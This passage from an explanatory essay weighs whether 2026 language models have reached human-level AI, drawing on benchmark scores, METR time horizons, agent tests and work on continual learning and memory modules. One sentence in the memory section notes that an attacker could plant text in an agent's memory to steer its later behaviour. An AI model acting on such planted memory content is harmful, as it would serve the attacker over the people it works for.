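Here xᵢ is the score on ability i as a fraction of its maximum, and a lower p means a harsher penalty. With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average and GPT-5 scores 57%. With p = 0.5, GPT-5 scores 49%, and as p approaches 0 its score falls to zero because it scores zero on one of the ten abilities. Combining the results over a range of p gives GPT-5 about 24%.

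Which average is best depends on the work. A mathematician with a terrible memory can rely on notes, but a manager who forgets every conversation with staff probably can't. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably gain points for reasoning, since they adapt well to unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But no model can score above 90 on their measure until it can store memories.

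### Exams, long tasks and whole jobs

AI scores on exams have risen very fast. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions in many subjects. The exam excluded any question that a leading model could already answer, so the first scores, in early 2025, were bound to be low. University of Sydney (2026) gives 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. With tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% in September 2026, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 that November. No one is an expert in all these subjects, so the best models are probably already ahead of any individual on this kind of test. But unlike most paid work, the exam consists only of questions with known answers.

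METR's time horizons are a closer measure of ordinary work. At a 50% success rate, the horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 and nine seconds for GPT-3. By February 2026 it had reached 14 hours and 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, though that model's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 1 hour and 3 minutes. Within a few months, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had roughly tripled the 80% figure.

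These estimates are imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but thought it could be from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Even if the estimate of 14.5 hours is accurate, that is about a twelfth of a working month, and METR's definition of AGI requires projects that last several months.

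Tests of AI agents also show large gaps. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A system with these scores can save a worker a lot of time, but an employer could not yet leave it to do a whole job unsupervised.

Open-ended work has been a particular weakness. Negele and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic's Claude could sometimes do work that would take a junior programmer hours, but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Robots were further behind, and impressive demonstrations often relied on a person controlling the robot remotely. The models have improved a great deal since then, so these examples are better evidence of how uneven AI's abilities can be than of what AI can do now.

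The fact that people still do most jobs is weaker evidence against human-level AI than it seems, because a business may need years to reorganise its work around a system that is already good enough. Negele and colleagues found mixed results on whether AI agents made office workers more productive, and some companies blamed their own disorganised data.

Whether AI now matches people across most cognitive tasks therefore depends on how tasks are counted. If every question or short assignment counts once, the best models of 2026 have probably reached human level. If tasks are weighted by their share of people's working time, long projects and skills learned on the job matter much more, and AI still falls short. Weighting by time seems better for forecasting AI that could replace human workers, so the fourth condition is still open.

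### How developers are filling the gaps

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the weaknesses that Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Khoja, had found. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, while people averaged 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott thought the main weakness that ordinary engineering would not fix was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience. They thought this would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models, but smaller than pre-trained transformers.

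OpenAI is relying mainly on further general training. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a spring 2026 interview, Brockman said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI had given up video generation and was concentrating on its core language models. It then trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, in its largest training run so far.

Developers have done more to build separate components for memory than for any other function. *Hippocampus* (2026), for example, presents a memory module for AI agents and measures how accurately and quickly it finds old information. But *AI Agent Systems* (2026) says it is still unclear what an agent should store, how to summarise it without losing something essential, and how to keep outdated memories from distorting decisions. An attacker could also plant text in an agent's memory that affects its behaviour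 long afterwards.

The two approaches may merge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested training models specifically to learn from their current context, and perhaps updating their weights as they work. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a small add-on whose weights keep changing with experience. Engineers would design the add-on, but it would learn through training.

If general training is enough, that will support the by-product view most strongly, especially if continual learning appears without anyone training for it. If developers need a purpose-built memory, the design view will have been right that prediction alone leaves something out. But Voss's stronger claim, that nobody can add the missing parts later, will have been wrong.

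The accumulation view would be stronger if a group of systems reached human level before any single system did. There are small signs of this already. AGI Society notes that OpenAI used one model to produce its Navier-Stokes proof and then another, GPT-6 Astra, to formalise and check it, so crediting Astra with the whole achievement would be a mistake. However, both were general models, not specialised ones.

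The answer also depends on when AI reaches human level. People who think GPT-3 or the first ChatGPT was already human-level can credit most of its ability to next-token prediction, and its breadth surprised many informed people. If the first human-level AI is instead a 2027 agent with a trained memory, developers will have worked on its general abilities for years, and hardly anyone will be surprised that it is broad. An early date therefore makes a "yes" more plausible, although it doesn't change what OpenAI was trying to build.

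### A different design

Another kind of system could still reach human level before language models do. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher involved in the early AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and that it would be more compact than a person and learn better from less data. Goertzel, who has used GPT-6 Astra, said that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

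A system that learns efficiently from experience would have its best chance of reaching human level first if continual learning proves very hard to add to language models. World models like those LeCun favours would have their best chance if the definition of human level includes physical work. In the tests that Khoja and Hiscott describe, the best models of 2025 were barely better than random guessing at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Still, no rival design has yet come close to a language model's breadth, and developers of language models can adopt a rival's best ideas or connect its system to their own.

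Language models might also help to design the systems that replace them. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "recursive AI" for a system that can do all of AI research and development by itself, and they say it could arrive before AGI. Suppose a language model of this kind designed a very different system that became the first to reach human level. That system would exist because of next-token prediction but would not use it, so on a strict reading the language models would not have met the fourth condition.
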